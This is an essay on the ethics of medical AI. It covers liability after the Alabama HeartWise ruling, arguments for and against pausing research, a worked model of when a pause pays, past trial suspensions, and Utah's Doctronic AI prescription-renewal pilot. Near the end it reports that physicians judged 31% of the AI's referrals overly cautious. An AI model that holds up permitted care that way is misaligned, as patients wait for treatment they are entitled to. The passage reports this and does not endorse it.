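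The Supreme Court of Alabama rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise, partly because of a clause that gave the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". But the court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for the accuracy of the rules in its software. Alicia Sampson had not alleged or shown a mistake in either, and her complaint did not claim that the program was badly designed. Her own cardiology expert blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a program meant for people in their fifties.

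The court also revived her fraud claim against HeartWise, because there was evidence that the company's website had helped persuade her husband to go. It revived the negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors because the lower court had dismissed them without being asked. So the ruling did not fully clear the developer or decide whether the doctors were at fault. A patient with evidence that the software was wrong might succeed where Alicia Sampson failed. This software applied fixed screening rules, and courts may treat a system that learns from data differently.

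The case is also relevant to the first claim. One of the doctors testified to having read Sampson's electrocardiogram and reviewed the report, but said that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died. The clinic had final authority over his care, but according to this testimony, that did not lead anyone to interpret the images in time.

### What doctors are asking for

In November 2026 the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the association also wants the law to require AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The AMA wants any hospital, insurer or vendor that requires the use of a particular product to be responsible for that product's harmful errors.

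*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) describes an AMA framework that would divide responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, contract terms that make one party cover another's legal losses. The AMA has made similar arguments for years. MedTech Dive reported on an earlier AMA policy that would hold developers, not physicians, accountable for system failures and misdiagnoses.

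The case for shielding doctors from liability is strongest when the doctor could not have caught the error. The AMA gives the example of a system that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may have no way to check what information the system used. In such cases c is close to zero however careful the doctor is, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot raise it.

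The shield is harder to reconcile with the AMA's other positions, because doctors who want to direct an AI tool can hardly disclaim all responsibility for the result. In June 2026 the AMA called for "meaningful physician oversight" whenever AI is used in patient care. According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, AMA policy also requires that such tools work "at the direction of the treating physician".

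The positions are compatible if the shield covers only errors that proper oversight would not have revealed. The condition that physicians use a product "as intended" does not settle this, and the wording of the vendor's instructions could decide who pays. If the instructions tell doctors to verify every output, a doctor who misses an error has arguably not used the product as intended, so the shield would not protect them. If the instructions do not mention verification, the shield might protect a doctor who never checked.

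Other groups also want someone else to bear the burden. Hospitals generally think developers and vendors should monitor how the systems perform, because a hospital can't easily find flaws in an opaque system. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants regulators to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described the danger of leaving responsibility with the doctor. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human may similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot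 disconnected and the pilots lost control. The pilots received much of the blame, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

Doctors are in a similar position when they did not choose the system, cannot see how it reached its answer and have only a few minutes per patient. He and colleagues would make these doctors responsible without specifying the time, training or information they need to do a real check.

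But there are good reasons to keep a professional answerable. A participant in workshops held by Redrup Hill and colleagues argued that AI systems lack a doctor's judgement, so humans must be responsible for safety-critical work. Doctors can lose their licences, and patients can ask them for reasons. Professional standards also apply before anyone is hurt, whereas lawsuits come afterwards and can be slow. The Alabama ruling came more than seven years after Sampson's death and settled only which claims could go ahead.

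This reply supports holding doctors accountable only for what they control. Developers have the most influence over e. A doctor's care and skill affect c and o, but so do a hospital's decisions to set the number of cases per hour or make a tool compulsory. If each party were liable for the errors it can prevent, it would have a reason to reduce them. Making doctors liable for every error would give developers less reason to improve their systems.

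Courts would still have to decide what counts as an error. Pathologists in the workshops distinguished errors, which fall below the expected standard, from discrepancies, which are ordinary differences of professional opinion. They assumed that only errors would make anyone liable, but Redrup Hill and colleagues caution that courts may not make the same distinction. The physicians who rated Penda's visits often disagreed about whether a diagnosis was wrong, so the distinction could matter in many cases.

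### Patients with no doctor

Patients who ask a chatbot about an illness at home have to check its advice themselves, and the British adults in the chatbot study often did this badly. No physician is responsible for the advice, so shielding physicians from liability changes nothing for these patients.

The US Food and Drug Administration oversees software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, which leaves out some of the AI in health care. Owens reports that the question of who would be liable for AI errors remains largely unaddressed, even as Utah moves towards AI care with less physician involvement.

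A chatbot can tell its users to consult a doctor, but that restores the check only for those who can and do.

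## Does the risk of errors justify stopping the research?

In 2024 National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, called for "an immediate pause on implementing A.I. in health care settings". Half of the more than 2,300 nurses it had surveyed said their employer used software to estimate how ill each patient was and how much nursing they would need, and 69% of those nurses said the estimates did not match their own. Where hospitals used scores to predict a patient's outcome or risk of complications, 40% of nurses said they could not change a score to reflect their own judgement.

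A mismatch does not show who was wrong. The union also has a stake in the answer, because it believes hospitals use such software to justify employing fewer nurses. But nurses can't correct a wrong score if they aren't able to change it.

The union's demand is about deployment. Using it to argue for stopping research requires assuming that hospitals and companies will use what researchers build before anyone has shown it to be safe, and that nobody can reliably prevent this. People who trust regulators to hold back unsafe products have much less reason to stop work on stored data.

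### The duty not to harm

Many ethicists think it is worse to injure someone than to fail to help. Nikolic (2026) explains in *Beyond Primum Non Nocere* that the bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress consider the duty not to harm generally stricter than the duty to benefit. If so, a medical AI system that kills one patient is not acceptable merely because it saves ten others. According to *Implications of Large Language Models for Clinical Practice*, the duty not to harm might require doctors to keep chatbots and similar systems out of care altogether if there is a non-negligible chance that they would harm patients and worsen outcomes. *Ethical considerations in AI for child health* calls for convincing evidence before anyone uses a system on children.

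The usual reply is that medicine could not function if this duty were absolute. Surgeons cut healthy tissue, and chemotherapy poisons healthy cells. Nikolic points out that doctors compare these injuries with the harm the untreated disease would do, since perfect health is not an option for the patient. Even philosophers who defend strict limits on harming people rarely think those limits hold however bad the consequences.

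The injuries of surgery are easier to accept, however, because the person who suffers them also benefits from the surgery and has agreed to them. Medical AI does not clearly meet either condition. A patient whom a system injures gains nothing from the good advice it gave to others. A defender can answer that the system improves every patient's prospects because nobody knows in advance whose case will go wrong, but this is true only if the system does not predictably fail certain kinds of patients. If elderly patients can expect worse advice than they would otherwise have received, the system makes other people safer by putting elderly patients at greater risk.

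The duty applies less directly to research on stored data, because its results can injure patients only if somebody later acts on them. Researchers still bear some responsibility for misuse they could easily foresee, but a duty to prevent it is easier to meet than a duty to abandon the work. For example, they could refuse to release a model until it has been tested in a trial.

### Precaution under uncertainty

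The precautionary principle allows people to act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. In its bill of rights for nurses and patients, National Nurses United takes this to mean that regulators should test and approve any new technology before it goes on the market, and that developers and the institutions using it should have to show it is safe.

Bærøe, Miyata-Sturm and Henden (2020), in *How to achieve trustworthy artificial intelligence for health*, explain that waiting for evidence of harm can be a mistake because it may then be too late to introduce safeguards. They also expect people in need of care, and governments with few resources, to discount distant risks in favour of a solution that works now. Digital monitoring of people with dementia, for instance, saves staff time today but could be a step towards wider surveillance. This reasoning favours acting as early as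 the research stage, while it is still possible to change course.

The precautionary principle does not automatically favour existing practice, though. Rosenqvist, Dustler and Brännmark (2025), in *Health Technologies and Impermissible Delays*, note that the same principle could support adopting a better cancer test quickly, because the current test may be missing dangerous tumours. When either choice could lead to deaths, the principle alone does not determine which one is cautious.

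If developers must show that a system is safe, somebody has to do the research that would show it. *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI*, a literature review, describes calls for continuous evaluation at several centres before hospitals adopt a system. A stop on all medical AI research would end that work too. A more consistent precautionary position would allow people to test existing systems but not build new ones. Testing and building are hard to separate, though, because the same patient conversations can be used for both.

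### Release without further checks

Research results can reach patients without passing through a trial. National Nurses United's *Risky Business* asserts that almost all AI in health care, unlike a new drug, undergoes no testing or validation. That is a campaigner's generalization, and the Swedish and Kenyan trials are exceptions. Michelle Mahon, a union official, says the American legal definition of a medical device leaves many algorithms unregulated, according to Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare*. She adds that the regulator reviews devices under an outdated framework, so even some it has approved may not meet the precautionary principle.

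Research may receive even less scrutiny. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) observe in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* that AI has spread faster in medical research than in clinical practice because clinical uses face stricter rules. A model can therefore go from lightly supervised research to a product that no regulator examines.

Publication also cannot be undone. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the release of AI systems that both attackers and defenders can use. The model includes a one-time penalty for open release, because nobody can recall copies, and a continuing penalty for misuse by people who misuse a system only because it is easy to get. The paper is about security, but DialMed raises a similar concern. A large company could build a drug recommender without the team's data and code, but a small developer with no doctors on staff might build one only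 because those materials are free.

These are reasons to control release, a much smaller step than stopping research. A team can publish its findings and give the data or the working model only to applicants who agree to conditions. However, fewer outsiders can then find mistakes that the original team missed. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. The right choice for a medical dataset will likewise depend on who is likely to use it and whether they could get something similar elsewhere.

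### Who takes the risk and who gains

Bonnie Castillo, executive director of the nurses' union, told a US Senate forum that hospitals adopt these technologies without the knowledge of nurses or patients. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose work Nikolic discusses, argues more generally that a favourable average is not enough to make imposing a risk acceptable. It also depends on consent, on how risks and benefits are distributed, and on whether a less hazardous alternative exists.

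The people exposed to the risk may gain little. Enthusiasts hope that AI will give doctors more time with each patient, but Sparrow and Hatherley see every reason to expect hospitals to have them see more patients instead. Bærøe and colleagues worry that a poor country may accept a system that gives worse care than a person would, because it cannot afford to hire the person, while the profits go to the company that sells the system. The patients who wrote the conversations in a dataset may benefit least, because their illness is probably over by the time anyone builds a product, and they may never use it.

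Supporters of the research can reply that none of this requires stopping it. Hospitals can tell patients about a system and let them refuse it, researchers can recruit volunteers for trials, and governments can redistribute some of the profits, as Bærøe and colleagues suggest. Patients did not agree to the present shortage of doctors either, so leaving things as they are also imposes a risk on them without their consent.

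But the reply works only for projects that take these steps. A project that copies patients' words without asking them and sells the result back to their hospital is still unfair, even if another project could have done better. The argument from consent and fairness is a strong reason to stop a project like that, and a weaker reason to stop one whose participants volunteered and stand to benefit.

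### What waiting costs patients

Rosenqvist and colleagues make a detailed case against delay, using the example of digital breast tomosynthesis. This screening technique combines X-rays from several angles into layers, so that a radiologist can find tumours that dense tissue would hide in a flat image. One randomized study found 48% more cancers with it than with ordinary digital mammography. Many clinics already own machines that can do both, but use them only for the ordinary method. One reason for caution is that nobody has proved that finding the extra tumours helps patients. Some tumours would never have caused illness, and treating them does harm.

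The paper argues that these clinics are nevertheless obliged to use the technique. It proposes that people must adopt a health technology if they can expect it to be better for patients than present practice and the reasons against it are not strong enough. Delays are "not morally neutral", because deciding to wait also means deciding to keep using the older method. On this view, anyone who wants to delay a beneficial technology has to give a reason.

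Rosenqvist and colleagues accept several such reasons. A technology may be expensive and hard to abandon once a hospital has bought it. Early adoption can make later research difficult, because patients may not want to join a control group. Some patients may end up worse off, and they would have a reasonable complaint even if patients in general gained. The researchers accept that precaution can sometimes justify delaying new drugs by a decade. Tomosynthesis on existing machines avoids these problems, and the researchers suggest that software for reading mammograms may too.

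DialMed's system is a harder case. Nobody has shown that its recommendations would be better for patients than a doctor's unaided choice, so it does not meet even the first condition for an obligation to use it. But only research could show whether they are better. If the research stops, patients lose a chance of a benefit, and the size of that loss depends on how likely the work is to lead to something useful.

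Nobody has a good estimate of what would be lost by stopping the research. In *The underuse of AI in the health sector*, Pagallo, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023) treat the loss from using too little AI as an opportunity cost, meaning the gains in quality and productivity that a health system misses, minus the price of buying and maintaining the technology. They admit, in effect, that attempts to measure this are at an early stage, and their figures for opportunity costs in health care come from studies of other things, such as visits to the doctor. They also warn that research may stay in laboratories and have no practical effect. To the extent that this happens, patients would lose less from stopping the research than its supporters suppose.

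There is better evidence that patients have unmet needs. He and colleagues began their paper with the Covid-19 pandemic, which delayed diagnosis and treatment for millions of people. About 1.2 million patients consulted doctors online through a single Chinese platform during that time. *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (GMJ News, 2026) reports on a medical journal commentary that argues people now ask chatbots about their health because they have trouble getting care, not simply because they like the technology.

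Opponents can accept this and still favour a different remedy. Deborah Burger, president of the nurses' union, says that 1.3 million licensed nurses in the United States are choosing not to work, and that better conditions would bring them back. Bærøe and colleagues add that when AI replaces people, patients lose reassurance and human contact, and fewer health workers are left to tell the public from experience what patients need. So AI should have to compete with other uses of the same money, though stopping the research would not by itself fund more nurses.

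### Finding and correcting errors

Researchers discovered most of the errors that critics of medical AI cite. Without tests on written cases, the public would not know that a chatbot had underrated emergencies, and Penda's clinics could not have corrected advice that nobody had reviewed. Mohammad Hosseini, who works on research ethics at Northwestern University, argues for small experiments in *Should we bring AI into hospitals?* (2023) because they let developers collect and address problems of privacy, accuracy and bias. Hosseini thinks a pause would be dangerous because developers would become less open about their work.

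This argument defends some research better than other research. Researchers who look for dangerous advice can make patients safer even if they produce no new system. If they raise a model's score without checking which of its remaining mistakes would injure someone, they may only make the model more attractive to buyers. DialMed is closer to the second kind of research, although its analysis of the model's errors is a useful start. Anyone who defends research as a way to reduce harm should therefore want more studies to measure harm.

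### Would the work just move elsewhere?

Hosseini compares technology to an unstoppable train. Stopping research at one university or in one country might change only who does it. Commey formalizes this idea in a model where withholding an AI system delays only people who can't get something similar elsewhere. Suppose the members of each group find substitutes at a constant rate, λ. Their average wait is then 1/λ years, and the share who have a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt).

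Commey starts by assuming that well-equipped attackers find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders at a rate of 0.70. Attackers would then wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. After one year, about 61% of attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. Under these assumptions, the restriction would delay the defenders it was meant to protect for longer than the attackers.

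Something similar could happen in medicine. If universities stopped using patients' conversations, the companies that run consultation sites and chatbots would still have their own. The stop might then mainly slow the independent researchers who check the companies' products.

But Commey does not conclude that open release is better. The rates are assumptions, and even a short delay can be worthwhile if people use it to prepare. A restriction stops only people who have no substitute, and they may include the most careless. Hosseini's train is also easier to stop than it sounds, because Hosseini wants to steer technology away from areas with a high potential for harm. If that is possible, work in those areas can stop.

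Bærøe and colleagues instead respond to the same problem by calling for shared international rules, which would leave fewer places for the work to move to. Without such rules, a country may find itself discussing a tool it would never have allowed its own laboratories to design, simply because another country has built it. The possibility that others would do the work weakens only the argument that stopping would prevent harm, and does not excuse a study that wrongs the patients whose words it uses.

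### DialMed's argument from purpose

He and his colleagues argue that the research should continue despite its inevitable ethical issues, because its purpose is good and the field has past achievements.

The conclusion is right if it means only that the existence of an ethical issue is not enough to justify stopping research. Surgery and drug trials raise ethical issues too, and stopping for any ethical issue would end all medical research. Critics have to say which issue is serious enough to justify stopping, and why.

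The argument fails as a defence of any particular study. A good purpose does not show that the means are acceptable, because researchers who sincerely want to help patients can still expose them to needless danger. Nor does it help to call the issues inevitable, since medical AI may always raise some ethical issue, but a team can often avoid a specific one.

The missing premise has to be about means. For example, research with a good purpose might be permissible if it is likely enough to help, no less harmful method would do as well, and the people at risk have agreed or face very little risk. This standard is reasonable, but the team would have to show that DialMed meets it. In the introduction, they give a reason to think that better online care would help people, but they do not show that this system would provide it. In the ethics statement, they do not discuss other methods or whether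 the patients agreed.

The appeal to past achievements has a similar gap. All seven papers that the statement cites also appear in the team's table of medical dialogue datasets. Three are about diagnosis, two about extracting information from conversations and two about generating replies. They show that programs had become better at handling medical conversations, but these tasks do not measure whether patients are safe.

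Earlier studies help justify the next one only if somebody looked for harm from them and found little, and if the next study resembles them in whatever made them safe. The more new ground a study breaks, the less support they provide. DialMed fits the second condition poorly. The team presents it as the first dataset for recommending drugs from medical conversations, and a wrong drug can injure a patient more directly than a wrongly extracted symptom.

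The statement's last step, which relies on doctors to reduce errors, is only as good as the checks that doctors actually make.

### Special review and gradual introduction

Some proposals would let most research continue but give somebody the power to refuse a study. Stanford HAI's *Urgent Call for AI to “Do No Harm” in Biomedicine* (2023) describes one by Carole Federico, Artem Trotsyuk and three Stanford professors. They would have experts from several disciplines oversee biomedical AI research and set acceptable levels of risk for federally funded work, which could mean banning certain types of research. Federal grants would go through a special review like the one committees carry out for embryonic stem cell research. Researchers would also have to consider a project's effects before their institution released the money, as Stanford already requires under its Ethics and Society Review.

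Reviewing each study before it begins has a clear advantage over a general stop, because the reviewer can address the dangers of that study. For example, the reviewer can ask whether the team plans to release a working drug recommender to the public, and request a change. Once a team has published its data, a reviewer can do very little.

Rules attached to American federal grants would not have covered DialMed, which had Chinese public funding, and they do not cover a company that pays for its own research. Review also takes time, and a committee that considers only a project's risks may reject too many. If Rosenqvist and colleagues are right about delay, reviewers should have to consider what patients lose when research is rejected.

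In SecurityBrief Asia's *Should AI in healthcare be paused until its decisions can be explained?* (2025), machine learning researcher Ricard Gavaldà opposes a pause and recommends that hospitals start by using AI for management tasks, then gradually add more dangerous uses. A wrong forecast of how many beds a hospital will need tomorrow is much less harmful than a wrong diagnosis of a lethal disease.

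It is sensible to start where mistakes do little harm, but it is not always obvious where that is. The software that troubled the American nurses was a management tool of this kind. It estimated how much nursing patients needed, and Cathy Kennedy, a vice president of the union, says that underestimates leave units short of nurses. An error in a staffing forecast can injure a patient just as an error in a diagnosis can, though it may be much harder to trace. Gavaldà's work at Amalfi introduces AI into hospitals through management problems, which is another reason to want independent evidence that these problems are the safe place to start.

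### When would a pause pay?

A simple model shows what a pause has to achieve. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose a developer has a medical AI tool that is good with probability p and faulty otherwise. A good tool averts b harms a year and stays useful until L years from now. A faulty tool causes h harms a year for t years, after which somebody notices and withdraws it. If the developer releases the tool now, the expected number of harms averted, less the number caused, is:

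pbL − (1 − p)ht

A pause of d years takes d years off the useful life of a good tool. In return, testing and repairs raise the chance that the tool is good from p to q. The expected result is then:

qb(L − d) − (1 − q)ht

The pause pays only if the second figure is larger than the first, which simplifies to:

(q − p)(bL + ht) > qbd

The left side is the gain from a better chance of releasing a good tool. This gain includes the harms a good tool prevents and the harms a faulty one would have caused. The right side is the benefit that patients miss during the pause.

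Let b = 100, L = 10, h = 300, t = 1, d = 1 and p = 0.7. If a year's pause raises the chance of a good tool to 0.8, it is worthwhile, because the gain of 130 exceeds the loss of 80. Raising the chance only to 0.75 is not enough, because the gain is then 65 and the loss is 75. The pause breaks even at a chance of just under 0.76.

| Choice | Chance that the tool is good | Expected harms averted, less harms caused |
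|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.70 | 610 |
| Pause for a year and learn nothing | 0.70 | 540 |
| Pause for a year and improve the tool slightly | 0.75 | 600 |
| Pause for a year and improve the tool more | 0.80 | 660 |

If nobody learns anything during the pause, q equals p, the left side is zero, and the pause is never worthwhile. Patients wait a year for a tool that is no safer. The model compares only releasing the tool now with releasing it later, and leaves out never releasing it. That would be the best choice if p were 0.2, because releasing the tool now would cause more harm than it averted (an expected result of −40).

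A pause can also be worthwhile without improving the tool, if it lets the developer discard a bad one. Suppose that a year of testing would reveal any fault with certainty, that nobody could repair it, and that the developer would release the tool only if it passed. The expected result is 0.7 × 100 × 9 = 630, which is better than the 610 from immediate release. A developer who would release the tool after a year regardless of the results cannot get this benefit, so a pause needs a stated condition for resuming.

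The case for a pause depends heavily on how long it takes to notice a fault. If a faulty tool stays in use for two years instead of one, the pause that raises the chance only to 0.75 becomes worthwhile, with a gain of 80 against a loss of 75. A pause is therefore easier to justify for a public chatbot, whose makers seldom learn what happened to a user, than for a clinic that follows its patients closely. Better monitoring can replace some of the delay.

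In the model, a pause delays deployment while research continues. Pausing the research itself is much harder to justify on this model, because research is the main way to raise q. It could be worthwhile if people used the time for work that had fallen behind the research, such as setting up a review committee or a system for reporting injuries. But a pause in which everyone just waits resembles the second row of the table.

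### What the model leaves out

The formula adds up harms as if they were all alike. *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* argues that different concepts of harm lead to different practical decisions, so choosing what to count is itself an ethical decision. A common approach is to count a treatment as harmful if the patient would have done better under an alternative. Sawant and Stensrud (2026), in *Counterfactual harm*, show that a formal version of this approach can produce circular rankings when there are three options. In their example of three tuberculosis treatments, B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. Comparing expected totals, as the model of a pause does, avoids circular rankings, but it still treats all harms as alike and depends on an ethical choice about what to count.

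The calculation, for instance, counts a death that the tool causes the same as a death that it fails to prevent, so it gives no extra weight to the duty not to harm. Someone who thinks that causing a harm is twice as bad as failing to prevent one can double h, which again makes the smaller improvement worth a year's wait, by 80 to 75. Two people who agree on every fact about a tool could therefore disagree about the pause. Someone who thinks that no number of rescues can justify an avoidable death would reject the calculation.

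The formula also leaves out fairness. It gives the same result whether the tool's errors are spread evenly or all fall on the elderly, and whether or not the patients who gain live in the same country as those who were injured. It also doesn't account for whether anyone agreed to take the risk. A pause that fails the test might still be right if people needed the year to ask patients whether they accept that risk.

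The formula also handles irreversible harm badly. A patient can recover from a rash but not from a fatal dose, yet the formula counts each as one harm unless someone weights them. It also assumes that somebody can withdraw a faulty tool after t years. If the developer has published the tool, copies may stay in use after people learn of the fault. That makes t long and uncertain, which strengthens the case for testing before release.

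Finally, a serious failure could make patients less willing to use later tools that work. Pagallo and colleagues list public distrust among the main causes of underuse, so a faulty release may do harm beyond the injuries it causes directly. Participants in *Cautious optimism*, a study of public attitudes to medical AI, differed in how much error they would tolerate. One expected AI to make mistakes but noted that people do too. Another thought it was premature to use the technology without safety assurances and testing. A pause might win over the second person if it produced convincing tests, but without them it would give neither person a reason to change their mind.

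## When has medical research been halted, and by what rules?

Medicine already has rules for pausing research, most of which come from drug trials. They specify in advance who can stop a study, on what evidence, and what has to happen before it resumes.

### A trial's own monitors

Many large trials have an independent data monitoring committee, usually a few doctors and a statistician with no stake in the result. Patients and their doctors often do not know who is getting the new treatment while a trial runs, but the committee can find out, and it compares the groups at planned intervals. It can recommend stopping because the treatment is injuring people, because it plainly works, or because the trial no longer has a realistic chance of giving an answer. The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, makes the final decision and usually follows the recommendation.

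Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a treatment does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% level will still show an effect 5% of the time. With five such tests spread evenly over the trial, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. A stopping boundary corrects for this by requiring much stronger evidence early on. The table shows a common version, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. The p-value is the probability, if the treatment had no effect, of a difference at least as large as the one observed.

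| Share of the planned data collected | p-value needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.000005 |
| 40% | 0.0013 |
| 60% | 0.0084 |
| 80% | 0.023 |
| 100% | 0.041 |

Committees often need less evidence to recommend stopping a trial for harm than for benefit, because more patients would be hurt while they waited for stronger proof. They also use their judgement, and can recommend pausing enrolment after a single unexplained death. Enrolment can resume if an investigation finds that the treatment did not cause the death.

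### Regulators and ethics review boards

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a drug trial with a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one under way. Sponsors generally have to send the FDA their plans and wait 30 days before giving anyone an experimental drug, so the agency has time to act first. The grounds for a hold include an unreasonable risk of serious injury, unqualified investigators, and too little information to judge the risk, so the FDA can stop a trial without proving that the drug is dangerous.

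To resume a halted trial, the sponsor has to answer every deficiency the FDA identified. The agency then has 30 days to reply, and the trial stays stopped until the FDA agrees it can resume. A partial hold can stop one dose or one group of patients while the rest of the trial continues. The FDA has a similar power over trials of medical devices.

Under US federal rules, an ethics review board can suspend a study it has approved if the researchers are not following the board's requirements or if participants have suffered unexpected serious harm. The board must give its reasons and report the suspension to the institution and the federal agency concerned. The rules set no statistical threshold or timetable, so the board decides when the researchers have fixed the problem.

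These arrangements suit research that can injure its participants. DialMed used only stored conversations, so a monitoring committee would have had no patients to compare, and a drug regulator would have had no treatment to put on hold. An ethics review board could have objected to using the conversations, but only if the team had submitted the project for review.

### Two deaths and what they changed

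Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had an inherited liver disorder that prevents the body from clearing ammonia properly. His case was mild enough to control with diet and drugs. In September 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a modified virus carrying a working copy of the affected gene, and he died four days later. The FDA found that the team had treated him even though his ammonia level exceeded the trial's own limit, and that it had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier participants.

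In January 2000 the FDA put all the gene therapy trials at the university's institute on hold. Other gene therapy researchers had also failed to report problems. When the National Institutes of Health asked those using similar viruses about serious adverse events, it learned of 691. Its rules required researchers to report such events promptly, but they had done so for only 39. The two agencies then began requiring sponsors of gene therapy trials to submit monitoring plans, and the university stopped its institute from running trials on people.

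Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, volunteered for an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University in 2001. She inhaled a drug called hexamethonium, developed lung damage and died in June. The researchers had missed reports from the 1950s that linked the drug to lung damage. In July the federal Office for Human Research Protections suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people, about 2,400 studies.

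The suspension was so broad because the office had found faults in the university's whole system of ethical review. For example, the review board had not discussed most new proposals individually at its meetings. The office lifted the suspension within days, on condition that the university correct the system and review its studies again. Johns Hopkins added review boards and required researchers to search the literature more thoroughly for a drug's dangers.

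### The dispute over what stopping costs

Johns Hopkins objected that the suspension was unwarranted and could endanger patients. The federal office had let existing participants continue where stopping would harm them, but researchers could not enrol new ones. Nobody had found fault with most of the studies. The argument for a broad stop is that nobody could tell which studies were sound until a competent board had reviewed them. It is stronger for a stop of a few days than for one of a year, because the harm to patients grows with time.

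Continuing a trial can also harm patients. In 1986 researchers were comparing the drug AZT with a placebo in people with AIDS or a related illness. The monitoring committee recommended ending the trial early after 19 of the 137 patients on placebo had died, compared with 1 of the 145 on AZT, and the researchers offered AZT to everyone. More patients would probably have died on the placebo if the trial had run to its planned end. But most participants had been in the trial for only a few months, so researchers could not tell from it how long the benefit would last.

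Stopping early for benefit can also make a treatment look better than it is, since a trial is most likely to cross the stopping boundary when chance has helped it. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 completed trials of the same questions. If the completed trials found that a treatment cut a risk by 20%, the stopped ones would typically have found a cut of about 43%. Critics replied that this comparison is biased, because trials that happen to get striking results stop early, leaving the less striking results among the completed trials.

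A committee has to weigh the interests of people in the trial, who may be getting the worse treatment, against those of later patients, whose doctors need a reliable answer. Neither group always comes first, which is one reason to agree on the stopping boundary before anyone sees the results.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, an American company, runs an AI system that renews prescriptions for people with long-term illnesses. The system is allowed to renew 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression (*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026).

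Patients first prove their identity and photograph the old label or pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against a national database and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent test results. It then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

Utah law would normally forbid this, because the software has no licence to practise medicine. The state's AI policy office can temporarily waive such rules to study a product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a 12-month trial with monthly reports, and lets the office or the company end it at any time for any reason. Federal law is a separate matter, but the FDA has signalled that it does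 not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The pilot has three phases, with less review by physicians in each:

| Phase | What physicians review |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Renewals soon after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | A random sample |

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking for the program's immediate suspension "pending further discussion" (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The members did not report any injuries, but they argued that every refill calls for a clinical decision, since the patient may have developed side effects or started a drug that interacts with the old one. Without that assessment, they wrote, a patient could stay on an outdated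 or inferior treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that the pilot was still in phase one, so a licensed physician was approving every renewal and the program already met the standard of care. It noted that the board's role is advisory, and that the AI office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. It also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and offered to let the board examine the results.

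The campaign group Public Citizen backed the board, arguing that technology officials should defer to the board on patient safety and that physicians under pressure to work quickly may approve whatever the AI recommends. If that happens, the state's main reason for refusing is weaker than it looks. That reason will also no longer apply after phase one, when physicians will stop seeing each renewal before the patient gets the drug.

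### What the first results show

About three months after the pilot launched, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where physicians had disagreed with the AI, Doctronic rated the risk to the patient as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to defeat the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

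Results for the first five months came out in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. So out of every 100 requests, the first physician held up 6 or 7 renewals that the AI had recommended, and about 2 of those had neither physician's approval.

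The 97% figure is generous because a second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had hesitated, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If the AI and the first physician both overlooked a problem, the case counted as a success. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small.

The AI's mistakes may more often be that it is too cautious. When it referred a case to a physician for clinical reasons, the physician judged the referral overly cautious 31% of the time. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more renewals, which would spare some patients a delay but could also lead it to approve more renewals that a physician would have stopped.

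In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the board that agreement rates alone do not establish that the system is safe to use independently. The College wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence from varied groups of patients, including evidence on whether the AI misses important problems, contributes to medication errors or serves some groups worse than others. It urged the board, until such evidence exists, to oppose any move to renewals without a physician's prior approval.

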